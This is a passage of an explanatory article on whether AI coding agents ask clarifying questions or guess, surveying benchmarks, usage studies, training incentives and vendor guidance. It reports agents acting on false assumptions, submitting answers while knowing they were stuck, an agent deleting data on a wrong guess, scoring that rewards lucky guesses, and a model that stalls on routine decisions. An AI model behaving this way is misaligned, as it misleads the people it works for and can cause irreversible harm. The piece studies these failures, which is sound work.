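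Li and colleagues also let the same two models ask questions while coding instead of beforehand. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%, and both models' understanding scores fell too. The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new facts. The agents may also have asked less once they had code to work on. This is consistent with the advice to keep working while a question is pending, which covers only work that doesn't depend on the answer. When an agent builds a program from scratch, nearly everything depends on what the client wants.

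The agents had instructions to look for unclear decisions, ask the client focused questions and check how the client would use the software. The scores therefore measure how well agents can ask questions, but don't show how often they would ask unprompted in ordinary use.

**SWE-Clar's client was simulated** and unusually helpful. It knew every requirement and was always available, and a supervising agent checked its replies before the coding agent received them. The supervisor sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and 46% of those sent back went from wrong to right. Real clients have no such supervisor. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and tended to give complete information at the start, and agents succeeded more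 often with them than with people. SWE-Clar's client was told not to volunteer everything, but SWE-Clar's pass rates are probably still higher than agents would achieve with real clients.

The benefit of asking could be much smaller and still justify the client's time. If failing the tests lost the whole $4,000 fee, a 43-point improvement would be worth $1,720 per job, far more than an hour of most clients' time. In practice, many clients would send corrections instead of refusing to pay, so guessing would lose less money.

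### The case for assuming

The best argument for guessing is that many wrong guesses in software are cheap to correct, and agents have made them cheaper. In SWE-Clar, the average model cost per task of questioning the client and building the software ranged from about 10 cents for the two cheapest models to $11 for Claude Fable 5.1. At 10 cents, an agent could build the program five times for less than a few minutes of a manager's time would cost.

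*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument. Its method compares the value of asking with the value of acting, including what the agent may learn if the user corrects a wrong action. When users could correct an answer to an ambiguous question, the method asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall, because answering and being corrected was often just as good as asking first. On simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied about as many of the user's preferences as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions.

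The argument is sound where corrections are easy and reliable. In the question-answering experiment, a simulated user read a short answer, compared it with what it wanted, and objected if the two didn't match. A reviewer can't check a pull request for the shop's refund rule as easily. Even if rebuilding the program costs only 10 cents, someone has to spend time reviewing it again. An agent that states its assumptions and continues, as OpenAI advises, makes a correction more likely, though it can only list the assumptions it knows it made.

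Users may also not know the answer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay, feels the tone of the first version is wrong, and can't answer when the assistant asks what tone they want. The researchers trained models to help such users work out their preferences, often by offering options. The 75 people who tried these models on writing tasks were more satisfied and finished sooner than with the alternatives. The experiments with simulated users are weaker evidence that open questions fail, because the researchers built those users so they couldn't name a preference until the model raised it.

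A clarifying question is easier to answer when it offers specific options. A shop manager may not be able to answer "What should the refund policy be?", but "Should customers get a full refund only before the parcel leaves, or until it arrives?" gives her a choice. If she still doesn't know, she learns that the shop has no policy. If the agent guessed without asking, it would set the policy itself and she wouldn't find out that one was missing.

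Finally, a working draft can reveal preferences that no question would have brought out. People often recognise what they want only when they see it. For example, a manager who tries the cancel button may notice that it's too easy to press by accident. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes a middle way, in which the AI first produces a rough draft, such as an outline or one finished sample, so the user can correct its direction before it does the whole task.

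Such a draft counts as a question that takes a few minutes to look over and may settle several matters at once. It has to be small, and the agent has to present it as a draft, or the manager may take it for the finished work. Drafts also work best for things people can see. The manager would notice where the button sits and how the email reads, but not what happens to the money when the parcel has already left. The agent would have to write out that case for her, which amounts to asking a clarifying question.

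## How often agents ask, and how well

In SWE-Clar, every agent had instructions to question the client before writing code. Most requests come with no such instruction, so the agent has to decide for itself whether to ask. Before it asks the shop's manager about refunds, it has to notice that "let customers cancel orders" doesn't specify who gets a refund. It then has to judge that the answer isn't in the code and that guessing would be risky. It also has to word the question so that her answer provides the missing information.

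An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another, and a count of its questions doesn't show where it fails. For example, when Huang and colleagues recorded no question in an AM-Bench run, the agent may have noticed nothing, or it may have noticed a gap and decided to guess.

### Telling vague requests from complete ones

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to measure the abilities separately in *Ambig-SWE*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, shorten each of the 500 bug reports and feature requests in SWE-bench Verified. The short versions kept the technical terms but lost most of the detail, and they usually lacked more code snippets and error messages than real vague reports do. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user, answering questions using the full report and saying so when the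 report didn't contain the answer.

In the first experiment, each model worked from the full report, from the short version alone, and from the short version with an instruction requiring it to question the user. All six models solved significantly more tasks when they asked questions than when they had the short version alone, with a relative gain of up to 74%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and DeepSeek-V2 59%.

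Those percentages are shares of the agent's score with full reports, but they are easy to misread, and the paper at one point describes the 80% as a share of the "performance gap". For example, an agent that solves 50% of tasks with full reports, 30% with short ones and 40% after asking has reached 80% of its full-report score but recovered only half of the 20 points it lost.

The second experiment tested whether models could tell which requests needed a question. Each model received either the complete version of a task or a short, vague one, and the team varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking. The table shows results for the mildest instruction, that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest, that asking was critical to success. "Needless" is the share of complete requests on which the model asked, and "missed" is the share of vague requests on which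 it didn't.

| Model | Needless (mild) | Missed (mild) | Needless (strong) | Missed (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved at both when the instruction grew stronger. Llama asked about nearly everything, so it was right about half the time, no better than chance. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solved fully described tasks about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

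This should have been an easy test, since the shortened reports look very different from the originals. However, the team only counted questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would have been recorded as not asking. The models are also old, with the newest dating from 2025. The table is still good evidence that a model's coding skill doesn't always predict whether it asks, but it is weak evidence of how often current agents ask.

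The models also differed in the quality of their questions. The two Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that a person reporting a bug probably wouldn't know. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked three questions on every task. In the experiment where it had to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0, compared with 4.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, but obtained only slightly more information. It sometimes asked which file to change, received the answer, and then searched for the file again.

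Later work on short programming exercises has mostly had similar results. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 exercises. One altered exercise asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. Among the six models tested, those that wrote the best code were not necessarily the best at clarifying. Letting a model reason for longer improved its code but hardly helped it spot missing details, and performance fell sharply as more details were removed.

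*CONTRA* (2026) reports that, on the same exercises, agents often fail to ask necessary questions when the model decides whether to ask. The agents tested used models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An alternative method generates several programs and asks about where their behavior differs. It catches gaps the model would have missed, but it also asks many unnecessary questions, because two programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about.

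Strong models can be efficient once a conversation has started. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven agents on 2,250 vague versions of programming exercises. GPT-5-Coder identified 66% of the missing technical details in its first message and had obtained 95% by the end of a scripted conversation. It obtained each detail after 1.5 turns on average, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The better models differ only slightly. The paper's text gives GPT-5-Coder a lead of about 20 points over the runner-up on the first-message measure, but its figures show 3 points.

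### Gaps that appear during the work

In all of these tests, the gap is in the request itself. But an agent often discovers a gap only after opening the files. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at the AI data company Scale, covers such cases. Half of its 300 tasks are software changes, and in the other half the agent turns an English question into a database query. The team took tasks that leading models could already solve and added three to five "blockers" to each.

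A blocker is a gap that the agent can't fill by searching or by guessing. One database task involves "overcrowded" schools, but neither the database nor its documentation defines the word. One software task requires the agent both to preserve and to strip out the information in a web link about who referred a visitor. About 42% of the blockers are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. The team rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default.

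The agent has a tool called ask_human and is instructed to use it when it can't find something out for itself. A language model with a list of the blockers and their answers responds to each question. If the question targets one of the blockers, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A broad question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" therefore gets no useful answer, and a question that touches two blockers gets an answer to only one.

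The team discarded tasks that models solved 5% of the time or more without the tool. They also required at least one model to reach 85% when it had all the answers from the start. Success on the remaining tasks therefore depends almost entirely on asking.

The benchmark scores the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two shares:

precision = questions that target a blocker ÷ all questions asked

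recall = blockers the agent asked about ÷ all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, five of which each address a different blocker. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 5 ÷ 50 = 10%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.1 × 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 55%. An agent that asks one good question and stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that asks four questions, three of which address different blockers, scores 67%.

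The formula prevents an agent from earning a high score by asking about everything. But it treats all blockers as equally important and all questions as equally annoying, even though the comparison in the previous section shows that they differ. Failing to ask about the wording of a warning counts as much as failing to ask about deleting records.

The models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they were given all the information at the start. The next table shows their results when they had to ask for it. "Solved" means the agent succeeded at least once in three runs (pass@3).

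| Model | Solved, software | Solved, databases | Solved, all | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 27% | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 39% | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 39% | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 9% | 33% | 21% | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 35% | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 29% | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
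| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 17% | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7% | 9% | 8% | 19% | 28% | 23% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1% | 14% | 7% | 41% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2% | 5% | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

The team's text gives best scores of 12% on software and 38% on databases, but its results table gives 32% and 39%. The software figure probably differs because the table includes GPT-5.5, which the written analysis doesn't discuss. The figures here come from the table.

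The low success rates understate how often the agents asked, because a task usually fails if even one blocker remains. An agent with an even chance of asking about each of four blockers will ask about all four in only 1 run in 16, and has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. Recall is a better measure of how often agents asked when they should have, and it was around half for the better models.

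More than half of the questions GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6 asked were relevant, but both models missed most of the blockers, so they mainly had trouble noticing gaps or deciding to ask. GLM-5.1 found more blockers, but more than three quarters of its questions were irrelevant.

All the models except GPT-5.5 did worse on software tasks than on database tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap in a software task with the usual solution, without identifying it as a gap. An undefined business term such as "overcrowded" is easier to identify as a gap.

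### How the models failed

A language model sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and people checked samples of its work. The GPT models of early 2026 failed mostly because they acted on false assumptions. They asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, although the tasks had nearly four blockers on average. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a database column called economic_resilience to find places with "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist.

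Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but many were too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 4.6 questions per task and explored at great length, often without carrying out the final step.

Elfeki and colleagues say that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented something, it recognised it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. But that figure comes from 9 of 20 runs on database tasks, in a version of the test that gave the agent no way to ask questions. When it could ask, the count was 8 of 20. This is evidence that a model can notice a gap and fail to ask about it, but 20 runs are too few to show that this is habitual.

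**Training improved how the model asked questions.** The team trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a numerical reward for what it does. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that hit a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned points equal to the fraction of blockers it had asked about. A model that asked five questions and hit three of four blockers would earn 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45 points.

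The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested on 30 new tasks of each kind. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on databases and 17 points on software, and the models solved more tasks. Each version also improved on the kind of task it wasn't trained on, though by less.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve. The improvement across domains fits that explanation. But every task in the benchmark has at least three blockers, so a model could also learn that asking usually helps. Its questions became more relevant and covered more blockers, which suggests it wasn't just asking indiscriminately. Nobody tested whether the trained model would avoid asking questions when a request was complete, which Llama failed to do in Ambig-SWE.

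### Results for newer models

The scores from spring 2026 are already out of date. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, listed these results on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.3% |
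| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The ranking's measure isn't stated, but it appears to be pass@3, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex score almost the same as in the earlier table. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 score well above their earlier results, so the testing probably changed, and it is safer to compare models only within this list. Claude Opus 4.6's score, though higher than before, is now half the best score. The commentary on the leaderboard page still names Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model and says that no model is good at selective asking, which the ranking beside it contradicts.

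The top three are too close together to rank, because each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points. Models from the same family can differ widely. Gemini 4 Carbon scored almost 12 points below Gemini 4 Argon, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than its earlier models at filling routine gaps from context and at asking when the answer could change the outcome. The model's 26-point lead over GPT-5.5 on HiL-Bench fits the claim about asking. The benchmark doesn't test how well models fill routine gaps, because the team removed those gaps.

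Some of the general rise may come from training on the benchmark or on similar tasks, since Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks. The agents also still have an instruction to use ask_human when stuck. A high score therefore means a model can find gaps and ask about them when it knows a helpful person is available.

Models from the same months look worse in SWE-Clar, where Li and colleagues found that agents stopped asking questions too soon. The two results are compatible because the benchmarks reward different things. In HiL-Bench, an agent can ask questions as it works and has only a handful of gaps to find, each with one exact answer. SWE-Clar's agents had to work out everything they needed to ask before writing any code, when no failures had yet shown them what they'd missed.

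### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude Code asks for clarification in ordinary work, rather than on benchmarks that leave out information on purpose. The company had Claude label about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 to early 2026 by how complex the task was and whether the agent stopped to ask for clarification. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

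In a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), Claude also sorted the agent's reasons for stopping. The most common were:

- offering a choice between approaches (35%)
- gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- asking for missing passwords or access (12%)
- getting approval before an action (11%)

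Only about one stop in eight was a clarifying question in the narrowest sense, though a choice between approaches often settles something the request left open. When people interrupted the agent, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or correct it. Some of those interruptions must have answered questions the agent could have asked.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would require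 more interruptions.

The approval figures describe an older version of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now reviews the agent's actions by default on most plans, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. A user who lets the agent run today may just have kept the default settings.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but lists several reasons for caution. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Features such as Claude Code's plan mode may affect how often it asks. Claude itself produced the labels, and the researchers couldn't read the sessions to check the labels because of privacy rules. The study also covers only one company's product, and that company trains its model to ask questions.

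A more basic limit is that the study counts the questions Claude asked but not those it should have asked. Complex tasks contain more decisions than simple ones, so an agent can ask more questions on them and still leave a larger share of the gaps in the instructions unresolved. Suppose a simple task has one gap and the agent asks about it half the time, while a complex task has four gaps and the agent asks about one. The agent asks twice as many questions on the complex task, an average of 1 instead of 0.5, but asks about 25% of the gaps instead of 50%.

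### How both findings can hold

The example shows how an agent could double its questions on hard tasks in real use and still miss half the blockers in HiL-Bench. The tasks also differ. Half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and many requests presumably left out nothing worth asking about, whereas HiL-Bench contains only tasks in which guessing almost always fails. Its scores show how agents perform when important information is missing, but not how often that happens.

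In an interactive session, the user can also supply a missing fact without being asked. If the agent gets a refund rule wrong and the manager corrects it after two minutes, the mistake never becomes a failure, though the agent missed the rule just as it would have in a benchmark. Anthropic's figures come from sessions with a person present, so they are a poor guide to unattended background runs.

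In the most direct comparison, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (*HiL-Dynamics*, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks inside commercial harnesses in May 2026. With the default settings, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3% of the tasks at least once in three runs, and Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7%. Both harnesses have a built-in tool for asking the user, but the agents seldom used it. So a product that asks more often on hard tasks in everyday use rarely asked in these tests for missing information that it couldn't find on its own.

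The team then added a second question tool and much firmer instructions to ask. Codex's average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and its share of tasks solved rose to 53%. Claude Code solved only 15%. GPT-5.5 could evidently find many of the gaps and ask usable questions about them, but it hardly ever did so under the default settings.

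## Why agents proceed without asking

In the HiL-Dynamics tests, GPT-5.5 rarely asked questions until Trinh and colleagues gave it a second question tool and firmer instructions. The model was the same both times, so a failure to detect missing information can't fully explain why it rarely asked before.

An agent that guesses the shop's refund rule may have been running overnight, with nobody there to answer questions. It may have been told not to ask. Or it may have seen no need to ask, either because it didn't notice the rule was missing or because it thought its guess was good enough. The pull request looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. A way to reach the manager helps an agent that has nobody to ask, but not one that thinks the request is complete.

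Experimenters can partly separate these cases by changing one thing at a time. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues encouraged models more strongly to ask questions in Ambig-SWE, the number of vague requests Claude Sonnet 4 missed fell by more than half, so it was able to ask many of the questions it had been skipping. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even with the stronger encouragement.

### Training with no user in it

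Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests, where the model earns a reward if its code passes. Suppose a task leaves out the refund rule, and the model's best guess is right 60% of the time. If passing earns a reward of 1, guessing earns 0.6 on average. Asking a question earns nothing if nobody in the training environment can reply, because the run ends without any code. Training strengthens whichever behavior earns more, so the model learns to guess. It would learn to guess even if it were right only 5% of the time, because it would still earn 0.05 on average.

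If the environment included a simulated user, and the model passed 95% of the time after hearing the user's answer, compared with 60% when it guessed, the same training method would teach it to ask.

Outsiders can't easily establish how far this explains the behaviour of commercial agents, because the companies publish little about their training tasks. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes current agents as largely optimised for autonomous execution, but this is background that the paper doesn't test. HiL-Bench provides a somewhat better clue. GPT-5.3 Codex missed most of the blockers in it despite being instructed to ask, which suggests that the model itself tends to proceed without asking.

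Experiments show that changing a model's training can change its habit of proceeding without asking. HiL-Bench's own training run raised both the number of gaps a small model asked about and the relevance of its questions. In *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on chosen examples) to recognise when a programming exercise needed clarification. It responded with questions 64% of the time, and its rate of good questions was 52%, more than double that of the models it started from, while its code stayed competitive. These results make it more plausible that training causes the habit, but they don't prove it.

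### Raters who see only the next reply

Models also learn from human preferences. A rater compares two replies to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind the rater preferred. If one reply is a finished cancel button and the other is a question about refunds, the button looks more helpful. The rater won't be running the shop when a customer keeps both the parcel and the money, so the comparison doesn't account for the harm caused by a wrong refund rule. A rater who saw how the whole job turned out might choose differently.

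*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage from OpenAI's rules for model behaviour that warns against a model that optimises for immediate approval, so OpenAI evidently recognises the general danger. But for coding agents, this is the least well supported of the causes discussed here. The argument for it rests on how the comparisons work, and showing that it matters would require training the same agent on both kinds of rating and counting its questions. Raters may also have good reasons to dislike questions, since many are needless.

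### Scoring that rewards a lucky guess

Most coding benchmarks run tests on the finished code and give full marks for a pass, however the agent arrived at it. A wrong guess scores zero, and so does a question that nobody answers. Suppose instead that a correct solution scored 1, a question 0 and a wrong solution −*c*. An agent with a chance *p* of guessing correctly should then guess only when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > 0, which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

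When a wrong guess carries a penalty *c* of 1, guessing raises the agent's expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, it must be more than 75% likely. Ordinary benchmarks set *c* to zero, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. Guessing raises the score further when a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent that guesses correctly 30% of the time would solve 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of such tasks.

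A benchmark affects ordinary users only if developers tune their products to it, and OpenAI has been unusually open about its tuning. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, its guide for developers who build on that model, recommends a set of standing instructions that OpenAI says it optimised against internal evaluations. One of the qualities measured was "bias for action". The guide suggests that anyone running evaluations increase the model's autonomy, "though in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". So at least one developer knew that the settings suited to a test differ from those suited to a person. The guide is good evidence of how OpenAI tuned the instructions, but it doesn't show how much benchmark scores shaped the model itself.

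### What OpenAI has told developers to write

The GPT-5.3-Codex instructions belong to a series of published advice in which OpenAI's position on questions has shifted.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding*, a guide to the model released in August 2025, includes a sample instruction not to ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions, because the model can always adjust later. The model should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it for the user afterwards. OpenAI presents this as one way to control an eager agent, and in the same tip it tells developers to specify when the model should check in. Developers who copy only the sample leave out that specification. The reasoning also holds only while the work stays on a branch, where an agent can still rewrite a refund rule before the merge. It doesn't apply to actions the agent can't adjust later, such as deleting a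 database.

The instructions for GPT-5.3-Codex are softer. They tell the model twice to implement with reasonable assumptions, and add, "do not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". A blocked agent should finish with a targeted question. There are firm exceptions: the agent must stop and ask if it notices unexpected changes in the files, and it must not run certain destructive commands unless the user has requested or approved them.

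"Truly blocked" is a poor test of when an agent should ask about the gaps that matter most. The missing refund rule never blocks the shop's agent, because the agent can always choose a rule and carry on. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues found that agents asked far less often when constraints were missing than when the goal was missing. The instruction therefore discourages questions about missing constraints, where a wrong guess is easiest to miss, while permitting the questions about missing goals that agents already tend to ask.

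OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guidance for its current models, asks the model to make assumptions that are reversible as well as reasonable, and to state them. It lists four grounds for stopping to clarify: a significant change in the scope of the task, a concrete obstacle, a decision that the user needs to resolve, and an irreversible or destructive action. This comes much closer to weighing the harm a wrong guess could do. The refund rule would now qualify as a decision for the user, provided the agent recognises it as one. The agent may also lack the facts to judge whether an action is reversible, as at PocketOS, where the agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging copy.

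According to the same guidance, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, which doesn't fit the usual complaint that agents proceed without asking. OpenAI suggests instructions partly meant to prevent this, telling the model not to second-guess itself or hand routine decisions back to the user. Whatever training did to earlier models, this one apparently stops more often than OpenAI thinks its customers want.

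Instructions are the cause with the best experimental support, because researchers can change them without changing the model. Ambig-SWE did this, and most of the models it tested changed how often they asked, though DeepSeek-V2 asked less when encouraged more strongly. A developer can't assume that an instruction will have the same effect on a different model.

### What the behaviour documents say

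OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents describing how their models should behave in general. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This guidance emphasizes the action and how much depends on the guess, so an agent could be quite unsure which folder should hold the holiday photos and still have no reason to ask.

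OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026, organising it around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent. According to Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions, the model should cover every reasonable reading of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. Covering every reading works well for a question about history but badly for the cancel button, which has to follow a single refund rule.

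The rewrite also moved a principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the top level, which no user or developer can override, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that waiting for a person during a long unattended task can waste a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways around the delay, such as asking a question and continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the time.

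Anthropic and OpenAI differ in tone, but they want much the same thing from an agent in the middle of a job. Anthropic's advice on long tasks and OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 are especially close, since both favour reversible choices and continuing to work while a question is open. Both companies also leave the hard part, noticing an overlooked requirement such as a refund rule, to the agent's judgement, because general guidance can't identify what an agent has missed in a particular task.

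These documents state intentions, so they are weak evidence of what agents do. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). A developer's instructions can also discourage asking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A company may therefore publish a general preference for asking when appropriate while its customers explicitly tell their agents to keep going.

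### Harnesses in which a question ends the run

If the model asks a question in ordinary text, the harness treats it like a closing summary, and work stops until someone returns. OpenAI tells developers to remove instructions that make GPT-5.3-Codex announce a plan or give status updates, because these can also cause it to stop before the job is done.

A question tool lets an agent ask the user something in the middle of a task. The model calls it as it would call a file search, the harness passes the question to the user, and the reply comes back as a result that the model can use at the next step. A scheduled job may have neither the tool nor a person available to answer. In its Codex guide, OpenAI advises scheduling only stable work and suggests that a workflow that still needs a lot of steering isn't ready for automation. This avoids the problem by choosing tasks that shouldn't raise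 questions, which is sensible for a weekly summary of commits but doesn't help much with adding a new cancel button.

Giving agents a tool is not enough, since the agents in the HiL-Dynamics tests seldom used the one they had. Codex improved after the team added another tool, but the team also strengthened the instructions at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. Other evidence suggests that products leave some of their models' ability unused. *CONTRA* reports that its method of finding questions caught more of the necessary ones than Claude Code or OpenHands, a publicly available harness, when running on the same language model. The team that built the method ran that comparison, using short programming exercises. In AM-Bench, changing the harness helped some models and hurt others, so probably no single design is best for all models.

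### A second agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster tested a setup that splits the work between two agents. The main agent explores the repository and edits the code. An intent agent reads the record of that work as it proceeds and looks for signs that the request left something out. The split is meant to free the main agent from having to keep checking whether it has understood the job while it repairs the program.

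They ran the pair on a version of SWE-bench Verified with vague requests. An article on a site about Codex, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives the results from the June revision of their paper:

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague request, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Main agent and intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
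| Full request | 70.4% | 72.8% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, losing the details lowered the share of tasks solved by 15.6 percentage points. The single agent recovered 6.4 of those points by asking, and the pair recovered 14.6. (A comment posted with the March version puts success with the full request at 70.8%, which hardly alters the picture.)

The pair asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, about three each time. On the remaining tasks it solved 76.9%, against 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask. With 500 tasks in the benchmark, that is 120 solved instead of 121, so not asking made almost no difference. The same figures imply that on the tasks where the pair did ask, it solved about 66%, against about 44% for the agent that couldn't. The intent agent was evidently good at identifying tasks where a question would help.

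The researchers used vague requests throughout, so the article is wrong to conclude that the requests were already clear in the cases where the agent didn't ask. The agent could probably work out the missing details from the code, or those details didn't matter to the tests. It is also unknown whether full information would have raised success on those tasks above 77%.

Kimi K2.6 reached the same overall score but was much more tiresome to use, asking questions on 87% of tasks and averaging 8.7 questions. A developer who compared the two systems only by tasks solved would miss this difference. With Claude, the pair also asked questions earlier than the single agent did. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, while the pair asked 85% in the early and middle stages, when less code depended on a wrong assumption.

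This is a large improvement from a change that requires no new training. But *CONTRA* tested the Ask or Assume approach on its short exercises and found that it often failed to ask necessary questions. The two results needn't conflict, because in a repository a failed search or a confusing test can alert the intent agent to missing information, while a short exercise provides few such signs. Some of the pair's advantage may also come from the extra computation a second agent uses.

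### Training for questions people can answer

A model rewarded simply for asking questions could annoy users. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to train a model to ask for information that affects the result and that the user could plausibly know.

One study began by measuring which missing details were associated with failure. Its coding agent solved 23.7% of 700 vague versions of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 43.8% when the requests were complete. Error information, such as a crash message, had the strongest association with success, followed by details of how to write the fix and then the expected behaviour. The margins of error overlapped, so the paper treats this order as a trend. The paper is also inconsistent about how often each kind of detail is missing. Its table lists error information as missing from 65% of very vague reports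 and expected behaviour as missing from 33%, but its text reverses the figures.

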